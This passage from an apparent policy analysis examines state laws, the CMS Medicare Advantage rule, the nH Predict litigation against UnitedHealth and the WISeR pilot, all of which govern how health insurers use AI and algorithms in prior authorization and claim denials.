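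The tool must consider the patient's clinical history "including demographic data", a phrase that isn't in California's text and may cause trouble. Age is relevant to many medical decisions, but race is demographic data too, and the same list of duties forbids discrimination. Insurers will have to work out which facts about a patient they may use and for what.

The act does not cover the denials that its supporters cite. The sponsor's announcement, the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), points to those that ProPublica reported at Cigna. Cigna issued them after treatment, and Washington's AI rules cover only prior authorization. An insurer that used Cigna's PxDx system on unpaid bills in Washington would not break those rules, though it might break other state law.

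The act also gives insurers a reason to be careful with automatic approvals. Once an insurer has authorized care, it may not later refuse payment by changing its mind about medical necessity, unless the request contained a material misrepresentation or the patient's coverage was lawfully canceled. If the insurer refuses anyway, it owes the claim plus 1% monthly interest, and the patient can go straight to independent review. So if software wrongly approves Mrs. Hale's thirty days of nursing, the insurer has to pay for them.

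The reporting rule is the act's main addition to what other states had done. Since 2020, Washington has required insurers with at least 1% of the state's health premiums to file yearly figures on prior authorization. SB 5395 adds "the percentage of total denials that were aided by artificial intelligence". Silverboard and colleagues describe this as a number, not a percentage, but insurers must also report their total denials, so readers can calculate the number.

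The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Prior authorization data reporting* lists 14 companies that had to file by September 15, 2026, two weeks before the statutory deadline. Their filings cover 2025, before the law existed, so the first percentage of denials aided by AI is a useful baseline. But insurers had no duty in 2025 to record which denials AI had aided, so some may have had to estimate the percentage.

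The phrase "aided by" is a little better than Maryland's "used in making the decision", because an insurer could hardly report zero if its physicians had read AI summaries or recommendations. But it is still unclear whether a summary alone counts.

The act also does not define AI for its reporting rule. Its definition applies only to the section that contains the rules on denials, and the reporting rule is in a different section, which defines neither "artificial intelligence" nor "aided". One insurer could therefore count fixed-rule software in its percentage while a competitor leaves it out. The commissioner can fix this with a rule or in the instructions for each year's reporting form.

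Even a well-defined percentage for denials would be hard to interpret without the percentage for approvals. Suppose an insurer reports that AI aided 60% of its denials. If AI also aided 60% of its approvals, the regulator learns only that the insurer uses AI on most requests. If AI aided 20% of its approvals, the regulator would have a good reason to examine some case files, although the insurer might simply be sending its hardest cases to the tool. The act requires insurers to report the percentage only for denials, but it lets the commissioner request additional information, which could include the percentage for approvals.

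The public may not see the AI percentage. The act requires the commissioner's annual report to include trends in total requests, approvals and denials, and detailed figures by type of service. It does not require the report to include the AI percentage, although nothing in it forbids publication. The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *2025 Health plan prior authorization data report* (2026) predates the requirement, so the report due by January 1, 2027 is the first that could include the figure.

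SB 5395 also covers the health plans of Washington's public employees but not Medicare's private plans. Its preamble states an intent to extend the same protections to Medicaid managed care "as soon as feasible".

### A $100,000 fine for 954 denials

SB 5395 sets no separate penalty for breaking its AI rules, so the commissioner would have to rely on general powers. A recent case gives an idea of the fines insurers could face. In 2025 the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner fined Regence BlueShield $100,000 for wrongly denying 954 claims for lack of preauthorization between June 2020 and May 2022. The claims were for physical therapy, chiropractic, massage, speech therapy and similar care. The announcement does not mention AI.

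Regence then reprocessed the claims, and the amount it paid rose from $11,139 to $85,982, an increase of about $78 per claim. The fine came to about $105 per claim.

These amounts are a weak deterrent. An insurer that gets caught loses the $100,000 and repays the $74,843, but otherwise it keeps the $74,843, so wrongful denials would be profitable on average as long as the chance of getting caught stayed below about 43%. Nothing suggests that Regence reasoned this way, and the calculation ignores legal costs and reputation. But a small software error can affect many low-cost claims that few patients will contest, which keeps the chance of detection low. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* makes the broader point that large insurers can easily absorb state fines.

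The case also falls outside the new law. Regence denied the claims for missing preauthorization, an administrative reason, while SB 5395's rules on who may issue a denial apply to decisions about medical necessity.

Another fine in the same announcement did involve software. A coding error led PacificSource Health Plans, an Oregon insurer, to send 116 members prescription drug denials that left out their appeal rights. Washington fined the company $25,000, about $216 per member, without needing an AI law to do so.

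### Utah: a notice on the website

The rule on denials in Utah's SB 319 comes from Arizona. Anyone who denies a preauthorization request on clinical grounds must exercise independent medical judgment, so Mrs. Hale's case would depend on the same evidence in both states.

The disclosure requirements are new. From January 1, 2027, an insurer that uses AI to review authorization requests must tell the state's Insurance Department, providers and patients. According to the National Law Review, the insurer must also post detailed, plain-language preauthorization requirements conspicuously on its website, including how it uses AI in the review. Becker's reports that insurers must also publish their approval and denial statistics.

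Maryland and Washington collect their AI figures for the regulator. In Utah, a patient could look up an insurer's denial rate and its use of AI before choosing a plan, or at least before an appeal. Researchers could also compare insurers that use AI with those that don't, if enough insurers still don't use it. As in Maryland, other differences between the insurers would make the comparison less reliable.

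A general notice is of little use in an individual dispute. It would not have helped the Cigna plaintiffs who had to show that PxDx had handled their own bills. According to the summaries, Utah's law does not require an insurer to say which tool processed which claim.

The disclosures may also lack detail. "We use AI to help process requests" could describe a program that reads faxes or one that recommends ending a patient's nursing visits. The Insurance Department can reject such a sentence under the requirement of detail, but only if its staff review the websites.

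### Georgia: permission with a condition

Georgia's SB 444, which Silverboard and colleagues misnumber as SB 544, begins by allowing insurers' reviewers to use AI and other software to automate tasks, reduce paperwork and help make decisions. The reviewers must include these systems in a utilization review plan that complies with state law.

AI may not issue an adverse determination to a patient until a qualified person or review company has conducted a utilization review in which a clinical peer takes part. AI also may not supersede the clinical peer's judgment.

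Georgia's law clearly allows an insurer to show its reviewer a recommended denial, while California's leaves the question open and Texas's is unclear. Texas bars a tool from making a denial even "partly", while Georgia authorizes one to take part. An insurer could therefore use the same recommendation tool legally in Georgia but at some legal risk in Texas.

Georgia's condition is also weaker than it first looks, because the clinical peer has to participate in the review but does not have to make the decision. Silverboard and colleagues describe the law as requiring a licensed provider's "review and approval", but the National Law Review's closer paraphrase does not go that far. In Mrs. Hale's case, the insurer would argue that its physician participated by clicking "agree" and that software cannot supersede a judgment it matches. The regulator's best reply would be that nobody can conduct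 a utilization review in ten seconds. If that reply failed, Georgia's law would protect her about as little as Nebraska's.

Georgia's approach has some merit. Insurers already use software throughout the process, and a law that accounts for this can include the tools in a plan that the regulator can examine. However, Georgia has no stated way for a patient to learn that AI took part.

Iowa's law also permits AI, but more narrowly. AI may do the first review of a request but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading care. The reviewing clinician's qualifications must match the requesting provider's, and the insurer must attest to them in writing to the provider, though not to the patient. Washington requires insurers to send the reviewer's credentials, board certifications and specialties to both the provider and the patient, so Mrs. Hale would find out if a dermatologist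 had ended her wound care, but not whether an AI tool had recommended it.

### Certificates, accuracy and a Colorado contrast

Alabama's insurers must certify to the state each year that their AI does not rely on group datasets, does not discriminate and is periodically checked for accuracy. California's health plan regulator collected similar affirmations once, when the state's law took effect. Certifying every year reminds a company's executives of these requirements, and a false certification could be easier to punish than a faulty tool. However, the summaries mention no duty to submit test results with the certification.

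Silverboard and colleagues describe the certificate as ruling out reliance on group datasets, whereas California and Washington bar relying solely on them. If the statute is that strict, an insurer could hardly certify any model that predicts one patient's needs from other patients' records. But the law is based on Medicare's guardrails for private plans, which are more permissive, so the looser reading is more likely.

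Colorado's HB 1139 covers more kinds of companies than most such laws, including pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers. Drugs accounted for more than half of the denials that Maryland counted in 2024, so this broader coverage could matter more than any difference in the wording about AI. The law also requires periodic audits of a tool's accuracy and reports to the state on its use, and it bars insurers from paying for psychotherapy delivered by AI. In the same session, the legislature cut back the state's general AI law and broadened an exemption for organizations subject to federal health privacy rules, including health insurers.

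### Downcoding in Indiana and Illinois

Most of the 2026 laws, like Maryland's HB 820, probably do not cover downcoding, so Maryland's regulator needed an older law to stop Cigna from doing it. Indiana and Illinois addressed it directly.

In Indiana, an insurer may not downcode a claim solely on the basis of an AI tool unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's medical record. This is easier to check than "independent medical judgment", because an access log can show whether anyone opened the record. Indiana also bars doctors from using AI to submit claims without a check by the provider or a billing professional. Insurers complain of "upcoding", in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the patient got, and software can do that as easily as it can downcode. A North Carolina bill that was still moving through the legislature in July would bar developers from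 building systems designed for upcoding.

Illinois set stricter limits on insurers and gave them until 2028 to comply. Its law bans any automated process that bypasses the information on the submitted bill to lower the billing code. Software may flag a claim, but a person must make or review each decision under the American Medical Association's coding guidelines. Manatt describes the review as physician-led, which is stricter than Becker's account. The law also forbids insurers to target clinicians who treat patients with complex or chronic conditions. Cigna's Maryland policy could have affected these clinicians most, since sicker patients tend to need more complex visits.

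The 2028 law adds to a rule Illinois passed in 2024 requiring a clinical peer to make adverse determinations. The older rule does not cover downcoding.

### Connecticut as a customer

In September 2026, Connecticut Comptroller Sean Scanlon announced rules on AI for the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which covers municipal workers. The two plans serve more than 270,000 people, according to Udoma (2026), in *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*. The rules did not need a new statute on insurers because the state is the buyer in these plans and can set conditions on how the companies it hires process claims and review care.

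A customer has some advantages over a regulator. It can demand data through the contract, and it can take its business elsewhere, which may worry a company more than a fine of the size Regence paid. It can also see all of its members' claims without waiting for a patient to complain. But its rules protect only the people whose coverage it buys.

The timing was not ideal for bargaining, because a buyer has the most leverage before it chooses a vendor. The Connecticut Office of the State Comptroller's *Comptroller Sean Scanlon, Anthem, and Quantum Health Announce Continued Partnership* (2026) explains that in February, after competitive bidding, the state chose Anthem to keep handling medical claims and to resume utilization management for the plans. The AI rules came seven months later, though the contract may have left room for them.

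Scanlon wants Connecticut legislators to pass similar rules for every state-regulated plan, according to Golvala (2026), *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*. In 2025, legislators considered a much stricter bill that would have prohibited insurers from using AI in coverage decisions. Susan Halpin of the Connecticut Association of Health Plans replied that insurers leave health decisions to humans (InsuranceNewsNet, *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers*). Becker's *How states are regulating AI in health insurance coverage* lists Connecticut among the states whose AI bills became law. That is doubtful, at least for a general rule on denials, because the American Medical Association's 2025 list omits Connecticut and Scanlon was still requesting such a rule a year later.

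Connecticut's insurance regulator has meanwhile proposed a third approach. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on December 4 that insurers would have to keep testing their AI and have a way to halt its unauthorized actions. Underwriting is the decision on whom to insure and at what price. A duty to test would go beyond California's affirmations.

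### The bills that did not pass

Most bills in any legislature fail, often without a vote against them. Manatt counted more than 280 state bills on AI in health care in 2026, and 29 of them, about one in ten, had become law by the summer. Bills on insurers became law slightly more often, with six enacted by Manatt's count, or about one in eight.

| Bill | Last known step | Position in December 2026 |
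| --- | --- | --- |
| Louisiana SB 246 | Withdrawn in the Senate on May 28 | Dead |
| New Hampshire HB 1406 | Died by early July | Dead |
| Oklahoma HB 3675 | Listed as pending on July 2 | Dead, since the session had ended |
| Pennsylvania HB 1925 | Tabled as of May 5 | Apparently lapsed with the session on November 30 |
| Rhode Island and Florida bills | Not among the year's enacted laws | Dead, since both sessions had ended |

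The National Law Review gives no reason for the withdrawal of the Louisiana bill or the failure of the New Hampshire bill. In July it still listed the Oklahoma bill as pending, but Manatt's list of the seven legislatures then in session does not include Oklahoma. Because 2026 was the second and last year of that legislature, the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

Pennsylvania's bill had more time and may have come closer to passing. Legislators introduced HB 1925 in October 2025, and by early 2026 they were considering nearly identical proposals, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions* (2026). Like Georgia's law, the bill would have kept AI from overriding a clinician's judgment. A tabled bill can be revived, and Pennsylvania's legislature was still meeting in July. But its two-year session ended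 on November 30, when unfinished bills lapse, and no report of the bill's passage has appeared.

In 2026 Rhode Island passed laws on chatbots, on patients' consent to AI in psychotherapy, and on telling patients when AI records a visit, but it did not pass its bill on insurers. This suggests that legislators were still interested in AI but could not agree or ran out of time on insurers in particular.

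## Medicare's rule on algorithms and the nH Predict lawsuit

Most 74-year-old Americans are on Medicare, so a real Mrs. Hale would probably not have a state-regulated plan. If she had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private insurer would still decide whether to cover her nursing visits, but under federal rules, which displace almost all state insurance law for these plans. More than seven months before California's governor signed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which writes those rules, told insurers how they could use algorithms.

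### What Medicare Advantage insurers may do with an algorithm

CMS issued its rule in April 2023, and it applies to coverage beginning January 1, 2024. The regulations don't mention algorithms, but they require insurers to base each medical-necessity decision on the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before an insurer denies care as unnecessary, a physician or other suitable health professional must review the decision. The reviewer needs expertise in the relevant field but need not share the treating doctor's specialty. Insurers must also follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Where those criteria are incomplete, insurers may write their own but must publish them with the supporting evidence.

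CMS explained how the rule applies to software in a question-and-answer memo on February 6, 2024. An insurer may use an algorithm or AI to help make a decision, but it remains responsible for following the rule. It breaks the rule if the algorithm decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and notes. CMS gave the example of post-acute care, which is care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility or nursing visits at home. A tool may predict how long a patient will need this care, but the insurer may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies.

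An auditor can check whether the reassessment took place. In Mrs. Hale's case, the insurer would need a record that someone had assessed her condition after the wound reopened, and a physician clicking "agree" after ten seconds would not provide one. But if a nurse had examined the wound the day before, the memo would not settle how long the physician had to spend on the file, or whether the physician could look at the tool's recommendation first.

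The memo interprets the rule and does not add to it. CMS enforces the rule mainly by auditing insurers. Patients generally can't sue an insurer for breaking it and have to use Medicare's appeals process instead.

Neither document sets a test for bias. In late 2024, CMS proposed requiring insurers to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision, and to ensure that any AI they used preserved equitable access. In April 2025, under a new administration, CMS finalized other parts of the proposal but not this one, and wrote that it would keep considering whether to regulate AI. The omission matters less in practice than it may seem, because Medicare Advantage insurers receive federal money and are therefore already covered by the federal antidiscrimination rules on decision tools that California's insurance regulator cited.

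### nH Predict

CMS's example closely matches nH Predict, a product that insurers were already using. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. nH Predict compares details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of about six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need post-acute care and gives an expected discharge date.

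Such a prediction is useful for planning. A nursing facility that expects a patient to go home in two weeks can start arranging help there. But the prediction is a poor basis for ending coverage, even if the tool is right on average. Suppose it predicts 17 days for 100 similar patients because the typical past patient went home after 17. If the prediction is good, about half of the 100 will need longer. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut off about 50 people who needed more care, and only an examination could show who they were.

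The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth's managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, or about four hours for a 17-day stay. If the target applied to an average across many patients, an employee could let one patient stay longer than predicted only by sending others home earlier.

### What the plaintiffs allege and what UnitedHealth says

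Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, stopped paying for his care in a nursing facility after 19 days, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023. His estate and the estate of another patient sued in federal court in Minnesota that November. According to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023), the proposed class could include thousands of people in 21 states.

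The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to override treating doctors, and that it knew the tool was unreliable because patients who appealed usually won. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) gives the alleged reversal rates as more than 90% for claim denials and more than 80% for prior authorization denials. Social media posts now say the AI has a 90% error rate, a claim that *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces to the 2023 complaint. Like Maryland's appeal figures, the alleged reversal rates cover only denials that were appealed, so they would not be error rates even if they were accurate.

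UnitedHealth has responded that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide that helps it tell facilities and families what care a patient may need, and says it decides coverage under CMS's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The plaintiffs could still have a case even if that reply is accurate. A physician may have signed every denial, as at Cigna, after case managers with a target to meet had decided what went into the file. The plaintiffs need evidence of what the case managers did when a patient's condition didn't match the prediction.

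### The February 2025 ruling and the fight over documents

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case for two main reasons. Medicare patients normally have to finish several levels of administrative appeal before they can sue, and these plaintiffs had not. UnitedHealth also argued that the Medicare Act preempted their claims, all of which rested on state law.

Judge John Tunheim ruled on February 13, 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. He excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals because he found that the process would be futile and that they faced irreparable harm. He dismissed most of their claims as preempted, including those under state insurance statutes, but let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. A court can decide these two claims by asking whether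 UnitedHealth kept its own promises, without imposing a state's rules on a Medicare plan.

The promise at issue is much like Cigna's. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents state that clinical staff and physicians will make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs therefore do not need the 2023 rule, which could not help Lokken's estate anyway because UnitedHealthcare ended his coverage before the rule applied. Tunheim, like Judge Drozd in the Cigna case, was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, and he made no finding about how UnitedHealth used the tool.

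The two sides then fought over what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The company wanted to deal first with whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians to decide the named plaintiffs' cases. It stood to benefit from this approach, since Cigna had three plaintiffs removed from its case by showing that PxDx had not handled their bills. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the plan in September 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). She found that splitting the process would cause delay, duplicated work and further disputes, Becker's reported.

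Elkins ruled on the plaintiffs' request for documents on March 9, 2026, in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the order directs UnitedHealthcare to turn over a broad set of documents about its AI-driven claims processes. The order does not make those records public, and parties often keep commercially sensitive documents confidential.

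In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification. The plaintiffs measure part of the class's loss as a "price premium", the amount by which members overpaid for a plan that did not deliver what it promised. This helps them seek class certification, because a court could calculate the overpayment without deciding how many days of care each member needed. In the latest dispute, UnitedHealth wants to add a filed-rate defense, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. In their August 17 *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth has known about the premium theory for months and raised the defense too late.

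Three years after the suit began, there is no certified class, and no court has found that nH Predict denied anyone care.

### Did denials fall after the rule took effect?

Medicare Advantage insurers have long had to report their prior authorization requests, denials and appeals to CMS, as KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains. KFF's yearly compilations of those reports cover both sides of January 2024:

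| Year | Requests (millions) | Denied (millions) | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that won in full or in part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 35 | 2.0 | 5.8% | 11% | 82% |
| 2022 | 46 | 3.4 | 7.4% | 10% | 83% |
| 2023 | 50 | 3.2 | 6.4% | 12% | 82% |
| 2024 (rule in force) | 53 | 4.1 | 7.7% | 12% | 81% |

The denial rate rose in the rule's first year, but only to slightly above its 2022 level. The share of appeals that succeeded barely changed. If the rule had made first reviews much more careful, that share should have fallen, so the figures show no sign of a large improvement.

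The reports are still a weak test of the rule's effect. Every Medicare Advantage insurer came under the rule on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and the reports do not record which denials involved an algorithm. Some insurers may also have changed their practices in 2023, after CMS published the rule but before it took effect. Of every 100 denials in 2024, about 12 were appealed, and about nine of those appeals succeeded, while the other 88 denials were not reviewed.

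The table also probably leaves out many of the decisions at issue in *Lokken*. When an insurer ends nursing care that is already under way, the patient can make a fast appeal to an outside reviewer that contracts with Medicare, and this process is separate from the appeals counted here. More relevant figures come from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute prior authorization requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise followed the purchase of naviHealth, but the figures do not show that nH Predict caused it, and they predate the rule.

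KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests in 2025, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. The increase from 7.7% in 2024 may reflect a different way of counting, because the 2025 figure comes from separate reports that federal rules required insurers to publish by March 31, 2026.

Reviewing the case files would be a better test. In 2022 the inspector general of the federal health department published a review in which physicians examined a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from one week in June 2019. It estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. A letter from lawmakers (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026) cites this report as evidence that insurers "routinely" deny covered care. "Routinely" is a strong word for a finding that would amount to less than 1% of all requests, although 1% of 53 million requests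 would still affect many people. Repeating the review on denials from 2024 or later would show whether the rule had helped.

### WISeR: paying AI companies to review traditional Medicare

In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, doctors have rarely needed prior authorization. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and some skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, a technology company reviews the prior authorization requests, and CMS encourages the companies to use AI. One of the six companies is Cohere, which also supplied the approval model that an insurer described to NAIC.

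A doctor may skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. If the company refuses a request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician. A formal appeal is possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay, so someone has to risk bearing the cost before an appeal can begin.

The companies earn nothing for approving a request. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how they are paid for refusing one. If Medicare typically pays $1,000 for a service in the area, and its existing contractors already denied 10% of claims for that service in 2025, CMS subtracts the 10% and pays the company 25% of the remaining $900, or $225. A company with a high quality score gets the full $225, one with a middling score gets 95% of it, and one with the lowest score gets 90%, or $202.50.

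CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A company gets one payment per patient for a given service and must cover the cost of every resubmission. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, and CMS audits its decisions and can withhold payment or end its contract. These rules discourage refusals that a doctor is likely to fight. They do much less for a patient who gives up, because the company then keeps its $225 even if the refusal was wrong, unless an audit catches the error. The quality adjustment can reduce that payment by at most $22.50. CMS pays companies roughly by the number of denials they issue, which Nebraska bars insurers from doing with their reviewers.

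The human-review rule resembles the state laws. Before refusing a request, a company must have a clinician review it and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". This wording, like Arizona's duty to "review the denial", suggests that the clinician starts from a negative answer. The guide sets no minimum review time and does not prevent the clinician from seeing the software's recommendation.

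Starting in July 2026, it also lets companies exempt a doctor from review if at least 90% of the doctor's requests are approved. Companies may lower that threshold but not raise it. They have little reason to lower it, because they cannot earn payments on an exempt doctor's requests.

### What has happened in the pilot so far

Most of what is public about the first months comes from about 1,000 pages of CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Companies often missed the three-day deadline for answering requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved.

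CMS noticed some of this itself and wrote to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026). It told Virtix that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. It took "full responsibility" and said that it had resolved most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review.

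Innovaccer, in Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Under WISeR's payment terms it would earn nothing on those approvals, so the software failure cost the company money without denying patients coverage. Ohio doctors still reported long waits, and one described patients crying in pain while they waited.

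Figures from Texas give some indication of what the clinicians do. *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from the health insurance research center Georgetown CHIR, cites *Washington Post* figures showing approvals of 62% at first and 84% after physician review. If the first figure is the share the software cleared, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests it did not clear, which would be far from rubber-stamping. It could also mean that the software referred many sound requests. The second figure may include requests resubmitted with better paperwork, which would make it weaker evidence for either interpretation.

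The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, Hannah Neprash and colleagues used health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of the services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, so the pilot probably caused the drop.

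The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what to submit or the companies fixed their systems. Neprash and colleagues could not tell whether the lost care was needed. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of AI, because the six states got prior authorization and AI reviewers at the same time. Some of the decline may come from doctors who stopped requesting approval, and nobody reviewed those cases.

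In May, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit agency, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. GAO reasoned that WISeR moves decisions from contractors paid for their review costs to companies paid from the spending they avert, which could change outcomes for patients. It did not find that the companies had wrongly refused care. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot in June, but the stopgap spending law that Congress passed, which expires on December 11, does not include the ban.

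## How insurers have responded

Insurers have mostly responded to the state laws by saying that they already do what the laws require. In February 2025, while Texas senators were considering SB 815, the Texas Association of Health Plans (2025) wrote to them that no plan should rely solely on AI to deny a request, and that state law already required a Texas-licensed physician to make every denial. The association quoted the state's insurance department as saying it knew of no plan that used AI to deny claims. In Maryland, the League of Life and Health Insurers told legislators that "no carriers ever make an adverse decision with an artificial intelligence system", according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

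The two groups nonetheless took different positions. The League supported Maryland's bill on the condition that legislators amend it, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025). The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) shows that the Texas group testified against SB 815 and the state's medical association testified for it. The Texas group objected that the Senate's revised text would interfere with insurers' checks on upcoding, according to its position summary, *TAHP Testimony Opposing SB 815 (AI in Health Insurance) Committee Substitute* (2025). The final act expressly allows AI for fraud detection.

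The sponsor responded that the insurance department lacked clear authority to monitor insurers' use of AI, according to a statement the Texas Legislature published with the bill. If so, the department's assurance was weak evidence, because a regulator that could not readily inspect the tools was unlikely to learn of a violation. The audit power in SB 815 is therefore useful even if every insurer already obeyed the ban.

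### The case for one national rule

AHIP, the national trade group for health insurers, opposed a 2025 Rhode Island bill on AI in coverage decisions. In its letter to the committee, AHIP (2025) asked for a federal approach and for states to rely on existing law where possible. It wanted insurers to report only after significant changes to their AI systems and called comprehensive reporting "cost prohibitive" without giving a figure. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, similarly argued in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that dealing with a patchwork of state and federal laws takes time away from getting patients the right care.

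State requirements differ. Maryland and Washington require insurers to report different counts of denials involving software, and a recommendation tool that is lawful in Georgia is legally risky in Texas. But nearly all the laws require a person to take responsibility for a denial. An insurer could probably meet that requirement in every state with one process, in which software can approve requests but not deny them, and physicians review the rest without seeing a recommended decision. The insurer would still have to file different reports in different states.

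States can also reduce these differences on their own. AHIP pointed out in its letter that Rhode Island had already adopted the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, which covers insurers' governance programs, internal audits and purchased systems. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who worked on the state's general AI law, doubted that the alternative to state regulation was a national rule. "The question is, should it be state or not at all?" he told KFF Health News.

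By March 2026, AHIP had softened its tone. Commenting on a new Rhode Island bill, AHIP (2026) did not object to having a person involved in medical-necessity decisions. It still wanted national uniformity, opposed public disclosure of detailed proprietary information, and argued that insurers should not be liable for unknown faults in technology they bought.

The liability argument affects many companies. Of the 76 individual-market insurers that answered the NAIC survey, 34 were contracting with review vendors that use AI, planning to, or exploring it. An insurer can't properly test a model if the vendor won't explain its data or validation, so there is a good case for requiring developers to share that information. The case for excusing the insurer is weaker, because the patient has no contract with the vendor, while the insurer chose the tool and can demand the information before buying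 it. California's act makes the insurer responsible for its contractors' tools.

### Faster approvals, and the doctors' reply

Insurers also argue that restrictions could slow care. The Texas association told senators that one plan's AI could process approvals up to 1,400 times faster than older methods, which would cut a day's wait to about a minute. In August 2026 the group's vice president told a Texas House committee that a tool from the pharmacy benefit manager OptumRx had cut the time for a drug authorization from 8.5 hours to under 30 seconds (Hutson 2026, *AI in Health Care*).

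These examples concern approvals, which the state laws generally allow software to make. They would be a strong objection to Connecticut's unsuccessful 2025 bill, which would have kept AI out of coverage decisions altogether, but they are a much weaker objection to requiring that a physician decide denials.

Doctors' groups reply that insurers already use AI and that the delays have continued. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told KFF Health News that doctors still face opaque decisions and "crushing administrative work". In a presentation to state insurance legislators, Carroll (2025) reported that 61% of physicians were concerned that AI is increasing denial rates or will increase them. This is evidence of distrust, but it does not show that AI has raised denial rates.

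Hutson's testimony also shows how the Texas insurers' position on regulation has changed. Hutson listed SB 815, which the group had opposed, among the existing rules and asked legislators not to duplicate those rules. Hutson then asked legislators to give the insurance commissioner the same kind of audit power over hospitals' billing AI and to require disclosure when AI influences a bill. The testimony cited an analysis linking AI-assisted upcoding to $2.3 billion in hospital bills nationwide. That figure comes from Blue Cross insurers, who pay such bills, so it should be read with the same caution as the hospitals' figures on denials.

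### "Never used for a denial"

On January 22, 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee questioned the heads of several large insurers about the cost of care. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told the committee that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News. A Cigna spokesperson added that the company's denial process "is not powered by AI".

The remark does not appear in Cordani (2026), *Written Testimony of David Cordani*, which mentions AI only as a tool providers use to increase their billing. In that testimony, Cordani wrote that more than half of electronic prior authorization requests get a decision within minutes, and that Cigna approves more than 80% within a day.

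Cordani's statement could be accurate even if software plays a large part in denials. Cigna maintains that PxDx is not AI, so a PxDx denial would not contradict the statement. A tool that only sorts requests would not contradict it either. One insurer told NAIC that a system from eviCore, a review company that Cigna owns, decides whether a request "is automatically approved or not". Such a system never issues a denial, but it determines which cases reach a physician.

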